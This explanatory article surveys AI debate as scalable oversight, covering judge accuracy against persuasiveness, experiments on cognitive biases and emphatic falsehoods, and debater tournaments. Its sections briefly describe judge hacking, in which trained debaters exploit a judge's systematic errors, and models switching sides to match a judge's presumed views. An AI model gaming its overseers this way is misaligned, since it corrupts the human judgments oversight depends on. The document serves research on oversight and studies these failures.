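# Judging AI debates by evidence rather than by persuasiveness

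## What a debate judge does, and what would make one independent

In AI debate, AI models argue for competing answers to a question, or for and against a single answer, and a judge then gives a verdict. The judge can be a person or another model, and is usually weaker than the debaters or knows less than they do. Researchers study debate mainly as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not check unaided.

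In an invented example, two models have read a short story about a cargo ship, and the judge has not. The models debate why Ines, the first mate, lies to the harbour master about what is in the hold. One must argue that she is hiding her brother, a stowaway, and the other must argue that she is avoiding a tax on the cargo. The first quotes a line in which Ines carries a second plate of food below deck. The second replies that the plate was for a sick sailor, and quotes a conversation in which the crew complain about harbour taxes. After three rounds, the judge has to choose between the two answers, having read several hundred words of argument and perhaps five sentences of the story.

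Suppose the brother is the true answer. The judge may choose it because nothing in the quoted lines supports the sick sailor. But it may instead choose the tax because the model arguing for it wrote more confidently or went last, or because the grumbling crew are in the story, even though their complaint has little to do with Ines. We can't tell from the verdict alone which of these reasons moved the judge.

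### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, sorted tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate. Next are tasks a person can't perform but can recognise when a machine does them well, such as a robot doing a backflip. The hardest are tasks whose results a person can't assess, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong and need criticising in turn. In a debate, two models carry this exchange through to the end. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a present-day example, in which an AI agent completes a whole research project in quantitative social science and even an expert would find the output very hard to judge directly.

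In a debate, two models see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making brief statements before a human picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The models may choose their answers, even the same one, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments dropped this feature and assigned one debater the wrong answer. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present it as an empirical claim, which could hold in one setting and fail in another.

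"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any one of these statements might well have believed the last speaker. The judge also sees only one line of argument, rather than every consideration for and against each place. That line is informative only because each side had a strong reason to attack the other's weakest point.

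Complexity theory makes this intuition precise by replacing the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. If one model offers a proof $x$ and $H$ checks it, they can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, the class called NP. If an opponent can then give any reply $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, which covers harder questions. With a polynomial number of turns, optimal debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

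Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts is false, and Bob says which. Alice must then split that half, and they continue until they reach a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that last number is prime. The argument assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs on the final step, and Irving and colleagues describe it only as an analogy. In the same paper, they worried that people tend to judge arguments by what they already believe.

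Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, using images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six lit pixels chosen at random, which it did 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and revealed three pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, or 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit beforehand. The lies that still succeeded were concentrated on a few digits. For instance, the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only lit pixels, which meant an honest debater could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright.

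So the judge's accuracy depended on what the rules allowed the debaters to show, and even more on the debaters being able to choose pixels but not fake them. Irving and colleagues treat this as a condition of the method, because a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### The information gap, QuALITY and consultancy

In 2018 no model was far better than people at argument, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who think better. The experimenter gives the debaters a source that the judge cannot read. This difference in access is called the information gap, and there is one in the story of Ines.

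Most experiments of this kind take their questions from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Paid writers read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Other people then had 45 seconds to skim the text and answer each question. The HARD subset contains the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of these people got wrong but readers without a time limit got right. Readers with unlimited time scored 93.5% overall and 89.1% on HARD.

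Debate researchers keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. They favour the science fiction stories in the collection because, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains, nobody can work out an obscure invented plot from general knowledge. In 91% of the paper's debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so one round exposed less than 2% of an average story. The judge also received a small penalty for every extra round, because debaters with unlimited time could reveal the entire text.

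Testing whether an opponent helps requires a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues used a setup they called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody argues back. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and double the consultant's word allowance, so that the judge reads as much as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from true-sounding ones, the model learns to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are. An ordinary assistant may be right much more than half the time, so it is easier for debate to beat consultancy than to beat the assistants people use.

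Hiding a text from the judge is also only one way to make the judge weaker than the debaters. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asks, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" For a task that depends on reasoning, the answer may differ from the one in QuALITY, where it is access to a text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a gap in capability instead. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments before lay people and weaker models, with no document withheld. Judges in such a set-up may already have opinions, so the experimenters asked for them before the debate. The choice of gap matters when interpreting the literature. In Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate beat consultancy when debaters had a hidden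 text, but without one it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

### Debates that have no judge

A second line of research uses "debate" to mean that models read one another's responses and revise their own. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes this debate for answer generation from debate for oversight, where a judge uses competing arguments to assess an answer. An early example of debate for answer generation is *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), in which copies of a model exchange answers to become more accurate. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) describes the process as a round table. Three different models answer a question, read each other's explanations and stated confidence, and answer again for up to three rounds. A vote weighted by confidence then decides the team's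 answer.

In a round-table debate, the participants also vote on the answer, so a persuasive but mistaken model may change other models' votes as well as casting its own. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three debating copies of the same model with copies that reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without reading anyone else's. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model. In long discussions, the three votes together carried roughly the weight of one independent opinion. Agreement at the end of a round table is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and no one outside the discussion has checked it.

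### Win rate and judge accuracy

Two numbers describe how a judged debate went. The win rate is how often the judge picks a given debater's answer, true or not, and it serves as the measure of persuasiveness. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the known correct answer. Over $N$ questions, let $J_i$ be the verdict on question $i$, $a_i$ the answer that the debater defended and $c_i$ the correct one. Then

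$$\text{win rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{J_i=a_i\},\qquad \text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{J_i=c_i\},$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

Here are five invented questions that debater X argues against debater Y, before and after X learns to write more impressively.

| Question | Who defends the truth | Verdict before | Verdict after |
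|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | X | X |
| 3 | X | Y | Y |
| 4 | Y | Y | X |
| 5 | Y | Y | X |
| **X's win rate** | | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Judge accuracy** | | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

X has doubled its win rate and halved the judge's accuracy. If the new style had changed only the verdict on question 3, the win rate would have risen to 3/5 and the judge's accuracy to 5/5.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) has debaters swap sides and averages their two win rates, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Suppose debater X wins a share $t$ of its debates when it defends the truth and a share $f$ when it defends the falsehood. Its win rate is $(t+f)/2$ and judge accuracy is $(1+t-f)/2$, so greater persuasive skill helps the judge only if it raises $t$ more than $f$. Khan and colleagues found that it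 did in their debates on QuALITY, but that result doesn't follow from the formulas alone.

Researchers can compute the win rate without an answer key, so they can use it in the cases debate is meant for, where no key exists. This also makes the win rate easy to mistake for a measure of success. On subjective questions, it may be the only measure available. For example, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measures how persuasive the debaters are but cannot measure whether the judge was right.

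### Four things "independent" can mean

A judge may be independent simply because it is not one of the debaters. This removes its stake in the result but does not give it any facts. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system with such an adjudicator. It rates each challenge and rebuttal, makes no arguments, holds no position and cannot see which worldview the experimenters gave each debater. However, the same model, OpenAI's o4-mini, plays the adjudicator and every debater. The results also depended heavily on the adjudicator's standards. In debates on free will, an "Empiricist" won when the adjudicator scored arguments on logic, and a "Supernaturalist" with much the same arguments won when it scored them on duty-based ethics.

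An independent judge takes its facts from evidence that the debaters do not control, but control comes in degrees. If the debaters in the Ines case may paraphrase freely, either can invent a plate of food. If they must use verified quotations, which a program has matched word for word against the story, they can't invent details but still choose which lines the judge sees. A judge that can ask its own questions makes part of that choice itself, as in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, where the judge queries a separate model that has the text. If the judge reads the whole story, the debaters no longer control the evidence, but the judge hardly needs the debate.

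Judges can still favor good prose over good evidence, so independence may also mean shielding them from style, such as tone, length, speaking order and displays of confidence. Khan and colleagues, for example, capped the length of arguments and had model judges read each debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders. What a judge attends to can matter a lot, though not in every case. In one story in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. In another story, relying on it brought no advantage.

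In the remaining sense, judges are independent of each other if their errors are unrelated. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote as a remedy for biased judges. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach about 90% by majority if their errors are unrelated, but stay at 80% if they all fail on the same questions. Model judges tend to fail on the same questions. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of one model the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert, and 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong however the prompts were worded. The copies had the same evidence and training, and discussion could not add to either.

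In the strict sense, a judge is independent if its verdict depends on evidence it can check, not on how well either side presents its case. Such a judge needs evidence that the debaters don't control and some protection from the influence of style. Giving it a separate role or enlarging the panel is not enough. Researchers have tried several designs that address different parts of the problem. Verifying quotations prevents debaters from making them up, and giving the judge its own access to the source also means it doesn't have to rely on the passages they select. Limits on length and tone address style, while mixed panels address errors that judges share. Safeguards during training keep debaters from learning one judge's systematic errors and exploiting them to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats this exploitation, known as judge hacking, as the default outcome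 of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

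## How presentation moves a verdict

A judge reading the debate about Ines responds to both the lines quoted from the story and how each debater presents its case. Confident wording may decide the verdict when the quoted lines are weak evidence, but hardly matter when they are strong evidence. A simple model quantifies this effect.

### Evidence and presentation as two terms

If a judge picks answer A with probability $p$, the odds of A are $p/(1-p)$, and the natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, or logit. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive log-odds favour A. The model treats the log-odds of a verdict as a sum,

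$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{verdict for A}) = e + s,$$

where $e$ is how far the evidence, as the judge understands it, favours A, and $s$ is how far the presentation does. For an independent judge in the strict sense, $s$ would be close to zero.

The same $s$ changes the probability a lot when $e$ is near zero and very little when $e$ is large. In the Ines case, the judge's only evidence is a plate of food and some grumbling sailors, so $e$ is near zero and style could easily decide the verdict. A quoted line in which Ines calls down to her brother in the hold would make $e$ large, and the same style would then have little effect. In this model, style adds the same push whatever the evidence. A real judge might ignore style once the evidence is plain, or might misread the evidence because of the style.

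Websites called arenas, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, use a model of this kind for their rankings. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena added features such as answer length to its ranking formula, to estimate which model people would prefer if all of them wrote in the same style. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a larger version to about 127,000 votes from a French government arena:

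$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \mathbb{1}_i+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f\Big).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability. The first sum, which stands in for $e$, compares the two competing models, since $\mathbb{1}_i$ is $+1$ for the model that wrote answer A, $-1$ for the model that wrote B and 0 for all others. In the second sum, $\Delta f$ is the difference between the answers in some feature of presentation, measured in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation was associated with higher odds of winning, by 11.0% for bold type, 16.8% for vocabulary variety and 8.3% for length. In log-odds, these are increases of about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.08.

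A longer answer may also be more complete, so the length term probably captures some substance. Zilinskas and colleagues make this point, and their comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better than the raw one. Votes collected outside experiments can't cleanly separate presentation from substance. An experimenter can separate them better by changing only the presentation of the same evidence, for both true and false answers.

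### Detective debates with one side rewritten

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University ran such an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models retold the facts, made their arguments and rebutted each other. Their instructions allowed them to interpret the evidence freely but not to invent any. The human judges saw only the debate, not the story.

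For each story, the experimenters made one plain debate. They then used one of four manipulations to rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal. Four stories, four manipulations, two sides and two versions of each gave 64 manipulated debates, or 68 including the plain ones. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

| Manipulation | What changed on one side | Shift toward that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
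|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The debater kept treating its first point as the standard for everything after | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Overlooked fallacies | The reasoning contained a common fallacy, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Ordinary facts appeared in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | The case was longer and included an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
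| **All four together** | | **8.6** | **2.9 to 14.2** |

No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect. Only 72 to 76 people saw each one, and the differences between the four are well within what chance could produce. The evidence supports only the pooled shift of 8.6 points. It is also doubtful that the length condition changed only the presentation, because the extra reason came with extra facts from the story.

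Liu and colleagues estimated the shift with

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y_i=1)=\alpha+\beta X_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if participant $i$ chose Side A, which always spoke first. $X_i$ is $+1$ if Side A was the manipulated side, $-1$ if Side B was, and 0 in a plain debate. So $\alpha$ plays the part of $e$, together with any advantage from speaking first, and $\beta X_i$ plays the part of $s$. The fitted values were $\alpha=0.448$ and $\beta=0.366$. They imply that 69.3% of participants choose Side A when it is the manipulated side and 52.0% when Side B is. Half of that gap is the reported effect:

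$$\Delta=\tfrac12\left[\sigma(\alpha+\beta)-\sigma(\alpha-\beta)\right]=\tfrac12\left[\sigma(0.814)-\sigma(0.082)\right]\approx 0.086.$$

With perfectly balanced evidence, moving a judge from 50% to 58.6% takes a push of $\ln(0.586/0.414)$, or about 0.35 in log-odds. If the judge is already 88% sure of the true answer (log-odds of 1.99), the same push from the liar lowers the log-odds to 1.64, which leaves the judge 84% sure. A judge who began at 99% would lose less than half a percentage point. These figures assume the push stays constant as the evidence gets stronger, which the experiment did not test.

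Overall, participants in the experiment named the culprit only about half the time, far from 88% and no better than guessing. Presentation therefore had about as much room to influence their verdicts as it ever could. The shift should be smaller in a debate with stronger evidence.

The raw percentages are more lopsided than the fitted ones. In the plain debates, 70.8% of participants chose Side A, compared with 66.9% when Side A was the manipulated side and 49.7% when Side B was. On these numbers, the manipulations helped only Side B, which spoke second, and the formula averaged that effect over both sides. But only 72 people judged a plain debate, so the 70.8% is uncertain, and a true figure nearer 61% would fit the symmetrical formula well.

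Speaking order is hard to assess here for another reason. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, and Liu and colleagues read this as an effect of order. However, the truthful side spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those were also the two stories that participants got right most often. The difficulty of the stories could explain some or all of the gap. (Khan and colleagues measured biases toward length and position in model judges, where swapping the order is easy.)

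Two features of the design probably make the 8.6 points larger than the effect in a typical debate. First, the experimenters screened the debates. Six model judges read each manipulated debate, and the experimenters kept it only if at least one judge switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they regenerated it. The result therefore describes manipulations chosen because they had already worked on some judge, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary debates. It may be a fair guide to a debater trained to win, since training also selects for whatever works.

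Second, the opponent's speeches stayed word for word the same as in the plain debate, so no opponent ever pointed out a false choice or restated the jargon in plain English. The case for debate is that the other side has every reason to do this. The experiment shows what manipulation does when nobody answers it, but not how much a good reply would undo.

The judges were poor at noticing the manipulation. In manipulated debates, 55% reported biased arguing, but so did 49% in the plain debates, which had none. Only 30% correctly identified which side it came from. Those participants chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but they were no more accurate about the culprit. This makes sense because the manipulated side was the truthful one in half of the debates. Distrusting a slick argument corrects for $s$ only if the judge also has some evidence to use instead.

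In manipulated debates, participants who cited physical evidence for their choice sided with the manipulated debater about as often as other participants did (31 of 45). A judge may sincerely cite evidence as the reason for a verdict even though the presentation helped determine which evidence seemed important. Familiarity with the particular bias also made no difference.

### A plain truth against an emphatic falsehood

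Model judges can also pick the wrong answer when it is argued more forcefully. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. Another defended a false answer emphatically, using emotional language and admitting no doubt. For example, the first model said that sharks can get cancer, and the second insisted that a unique immune system prevents it. A third model read both answers in random order, picked one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

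The main measure is the persuasion override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer:

$$\text{POR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{judge picks the false answer on question } i\}.$$

Because the emphatic debater is always wrong, this is that debater's win rate, and it is also 1 minus judge accuracy. A second version gives more weight to errors the judge was sure of:

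$$\text{CW-POR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\text{judge picks the false answer on question } i\}\,c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i}.$$

The confidence $c_i$ is the judge's own rating, rescaled to a maximum of 1, multiplied by the probability that the model internally gives to its choice over the alternative. A rating of 4 out of 5 and an internal probability of 0.92 give $0.8\times0.92=0.736$. If a judge makes one error with confidence 0.9 and gives three correct verdicts with confidence 0.6, its override rate is 25%, but its weighted rate is $0.9/2.7$, or 33%. The two rates would be equal if its confidence were the same every time.

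The experiment covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Even the smaller ones wrote false arguments that led judges to reject the truth, and the judges were often confident when they were wrong. Agarwal and Khanna also varied the word limit, which was the same for both sides, from 30 to 300 words. Most of the models had their lowest weighted rate at 90 to 120 words. Above 120 words, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B, while two others returned to higher rates at 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest, but did not test, that very short answers give the judge too little to go on and very long ones overwhelm it with persuasive cues.

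These results are weak evidence about debate. There was one turn and no rebuttal, the models were small even for 2025, and the same model family filled all three roles, so the judge may have shared the misconceptions it was supposed to catch. The false answer was always presented emphatically, and the true answer never was. The experiment also did not record what the judge would have answered with no arguments, so a judge that already believed sharks can't get cancer would be counted as persuaded. In the model, a high override rate could come from $s$ or from an $e$ that was negative to begin with.

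### Persuasion that does not look like rhetoric

In both experiments, the manipulated text had features that a careful reader could in principle learn to spot. More recent work suggests that a judge can go wrong without such features. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 model judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The judges could check the answer against the image.

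The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average without an explanation, 29.7% with a plain explanation, and 29.9% with one of 41 deliberate persuasion techniques. The techniques therefore added nothing to the effect of a plain explanation. Cai and colleagues also had models rate how rhetorical each technique was, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the techniques misled the judges. Whether the explanation fitted the answer mattered more. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter.

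Explanations also made the judges accept more of the correct answers. Cai and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a standard way of distinguishing how well someone tells true from false from how readily they say "true". If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers rejected, $R_c$ the share of correct answers rejected and $z$ the function that converts a share to a score on the normal curve, then

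$$d'=z(R_w)-z(R_c),\qquad c=\tfrac12\left[z(R_w)+z(R_c)\right].$$

A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more easily. Explanations lowered $c$ by 0.39 to 0.45 and left average $d'$ roughly unchanged. This shift looks much like the presentation term, a push toward whatever answer the text supports. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judge also accepted more correct answers, which offset most of the extra errors.

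The effect varied by model. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations. The judges also assessed single answers, whereas in a debate both sides explain themselves. A general readiness to accept explanations might therefore cancel out, unless one side gives better or more explanations. Separating content from form is also difficult in two-sided cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) attempts it for model judges of legal disputes.

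The number of claims seems to matter for human listeners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, a person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points more than an unrelated conversation did. They were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. Debaters who had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

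The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the experimenters then limited it to about 55 words per message and a delay of 92 seconds, close to the coached debaters' own pace, its advantage over them disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation ($r=0.05$) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up.

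Emphatic language did not explain the AI's advantage, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans did. This was partly because the experimenters had instructed the models to persuade by giving information. They also restricted length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The most likely explanation is that the AI supplied more information quickly, though a correlation across 13 conditions does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people.

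These were also conversations about policy, with no opponent and no correct answer. In *This House Debates AI*, by contrast, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against experienced human debaters. Llama is older than most of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so the difference may reflect the model as much as the presence of an opponent. An opponent can challenge false claims, but answering a claim often takes more words than making it. Under equal word limits, if one debater makes a dozen claims, the other may leave several unanswered.

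A persuasive debater may sound calm and well informed. Telling a judge to distrust emotional or inflated language would not help much against such a debater, and rewriting both sides in the same flat tone would leave all of its claims in place. A judge that cannot check a claim tends to count it as evidence, so in the model, a false claim in a neutral tone enters through $e$ rather than $s$.

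## When the more persuasive debater is also the truthful one

A debater that defends the true answer can also learn to persuade, and it starts with an advantage. If both debaters have read the same story, the truthful one usually has better lines to quote and fewer passages to explain away. More skill should let it use this advantage better. In the earlier notation, skill helps the judge as long as it raises $t$, the win rate when defending the truth, more than it raises $f$, the win rate when defending a falsehood.

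### A tournament of debaters

Khan and colleagues tested this on QuALITY stories, using older models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. They made 20 debaters from four models by varying how persuasive each model was, without retraining it. They mainly used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N drafts of an argument and a second model picks the one most likely to convince the judge. The second model could not read the story, so it chose the draft that sounded convincing to a reader in the judge's position, without being able to check which draft was true.

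Each debater then played four matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. From the results, Khan and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

This is the log-odds scale in other units, since a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Each debater also had one rating for defending correct answers, $E^C$, and another for defending incorrect ones, $E^I$. When a debater meets a copy of itself, the formula predicts that

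$$\text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E^C-E^I)/400}}.$$

The judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings. A gap of 100 points gives an accuracy of 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. If extra skill added 150 points to both ratings, the debater would beat more opponents, but the judge would be no more accurate.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When debaters then argued against copies of themselves on a separate set of questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. The correct side also had an advantage with other model judges.

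For the main comparison, they used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and the consultant, choosing the best of 16 drafts.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

A model judge without help did no better than guessing between the two answers. The last human figure comes from the original QuALITY readers. Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum because they kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. The human judges spent more than a thousand hours on the study. They were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. People judging a consultancy still did slightly better than models judging a debate, so the choice of judge mattered a great deal, in addition to the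 presence of an opponent.

Persuasive skill had the opposite effect in consultancy. As selection made the consultants more convincing, those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and judge accuracy fell. If a consultant convinced the judge every time, $t$ and $f$ would both be 1, and accuracy, which is $(1+t-f)/2$, would be 50%. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, one must lose, so $t+f=1$ and accuracy is $t$. Both copies can therefore improve without pushing accuracy toward chance, though the formulas don't explain why $t$ rose.

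In Khan and colleagues' study, persuasiveness favored the truthful debater, probably in part because the debaters could show verified quotations and the judge was told to trust no others. Another likely reason is that readers had rated each question as unambiguous, so the text probably offered strong support for the right answer. Khan and colleagues describe the result as evidence from one domain.

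### Do models argue better for what they believe?

The truthful debater might also win for a reason unrelated to the story, perhaps because a model argues less well for an answer it believes is false. The 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie seems to depend on something like this, because a debater who sincerely defends a falsehood is not lying and may be as fluent as anyone.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* looked for this effect in questions with no correct answer and no text to quote, most of them moral dilemmas. The experimenters asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions, asking each one five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's answer as its belief. They concede that this is a relatively weak measure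 of belief. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed, and the same pattern appeared in consultancy. The experimenters read this as support for the 2018 claim.

However, the judge's own opinions could explain much of the result. In debates where both sides wrote their speeches simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models defending each side. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same side. The debating models shared many views, such as consistently putting obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. If the judge shared those views, a model arguing for its own belief was usually also arguing for the judge's, and would have won more often even with arguments of the same quality.

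A further test makes this explanation more plausible. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, and tended to find more evidence in them. The experimenters suggest that defending a view one rejects may take more elaboration, as lying does for people. GPT-5-chat therefore preferred arguments from the side that lost more often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models won by arguing better for what they believed, although a different model judged the debates and may have had different standards.

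The experimenters also let models choose which side to defend. Models often switched to the judge's supposed side when the instructions described a judge who disagreed with them, but rarely switched without that description. So in the original form of debate, where debaters choose their own answers, a debater may try to win by choosing the answer the judge already prefers.

### True facts that each side selects

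Debaters who can quote a story still pick the lines that help them. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied how this selection affects an otherwise ideal judge.

In their model, the world is a list of facts, and debaters reveal one per turn. They never invent facts, because the judge could test a false one and penalise whoever made it up. The judge also weighs each fact correctly and ignores style, so $s$ is zero in the earlier model of a verdict. The judge's only weaknesses are that it will consider just $N$ facts from each side and that it treats them as if nobody had selected them.

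Suppose the facts are independent pieces of evidence about whether answer A is true. By Bayes' rule, learning fact $j$ shifts the judge's log-odds by

$$\mathrm{ev}_j=\log\frac{P(\text{fact } j\mid \text{A is true})}{P(\text{fact } j\mid \text{A is false})},$$

and these shifts add up. Each debater therefore does best by revealing the $N$ facts that favour it most. Starting from prior log-odds $p_0$, the judge ends at

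$$p_0+\mathrm{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N-\mathrm{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N,$$

where $\mathrm{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N$ is the combined strength of the $N$ best facts for A, and $\mathrm{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N$ the combined strength of the $N$ best facts against it. Someone who knew every fact would add up all of them. The judge misses that total by $R^{\uparrow}_N-R^{\downarrow}_N$, the strength of the unused facts for A minus the strength of the unused facts against it. So the verdict is accurate if both sides have left out about the same amount, even if that amount is large.

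In the story of Ines, let A be the false answer, that she is avoiding a tax, and let the judge start with no preference ($p_0=0$). Suppose the story contains six relevant facts. Three favour the tax: Ines once asked a clerk what a false declaration would save her (+3), the crew grumble about harbour taxes (+1), and the ship is in debt (+1). The other three favour the brother: she carries a second plate of food below deck (−2), a blanket is missing from her cabin (−2), and a sailor hears a man cough in the hold (−2). The total is −1, so a reader who knew all six facts would give the tax a probability of 27% and pick the brother.

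| Facts from each side | Facts for the tax | Facts for the brother | Judge's log-odds | Probability of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −2 | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | +3, +1 | −2, −2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | +3, +1, +1 | −2, −2, −2 | −1 | 27% |

After hearing one fact from each side, the judge picks the tax with some confidence. After two each, it can only guess, and it needs all six to get the answer right. Nobody has lied or used a rhetorical trick. The tax has one striking fact in its favour, while the brother has several solid ones, so a judge who hears only a short debate can choose wrongly even though all the evidence is true.

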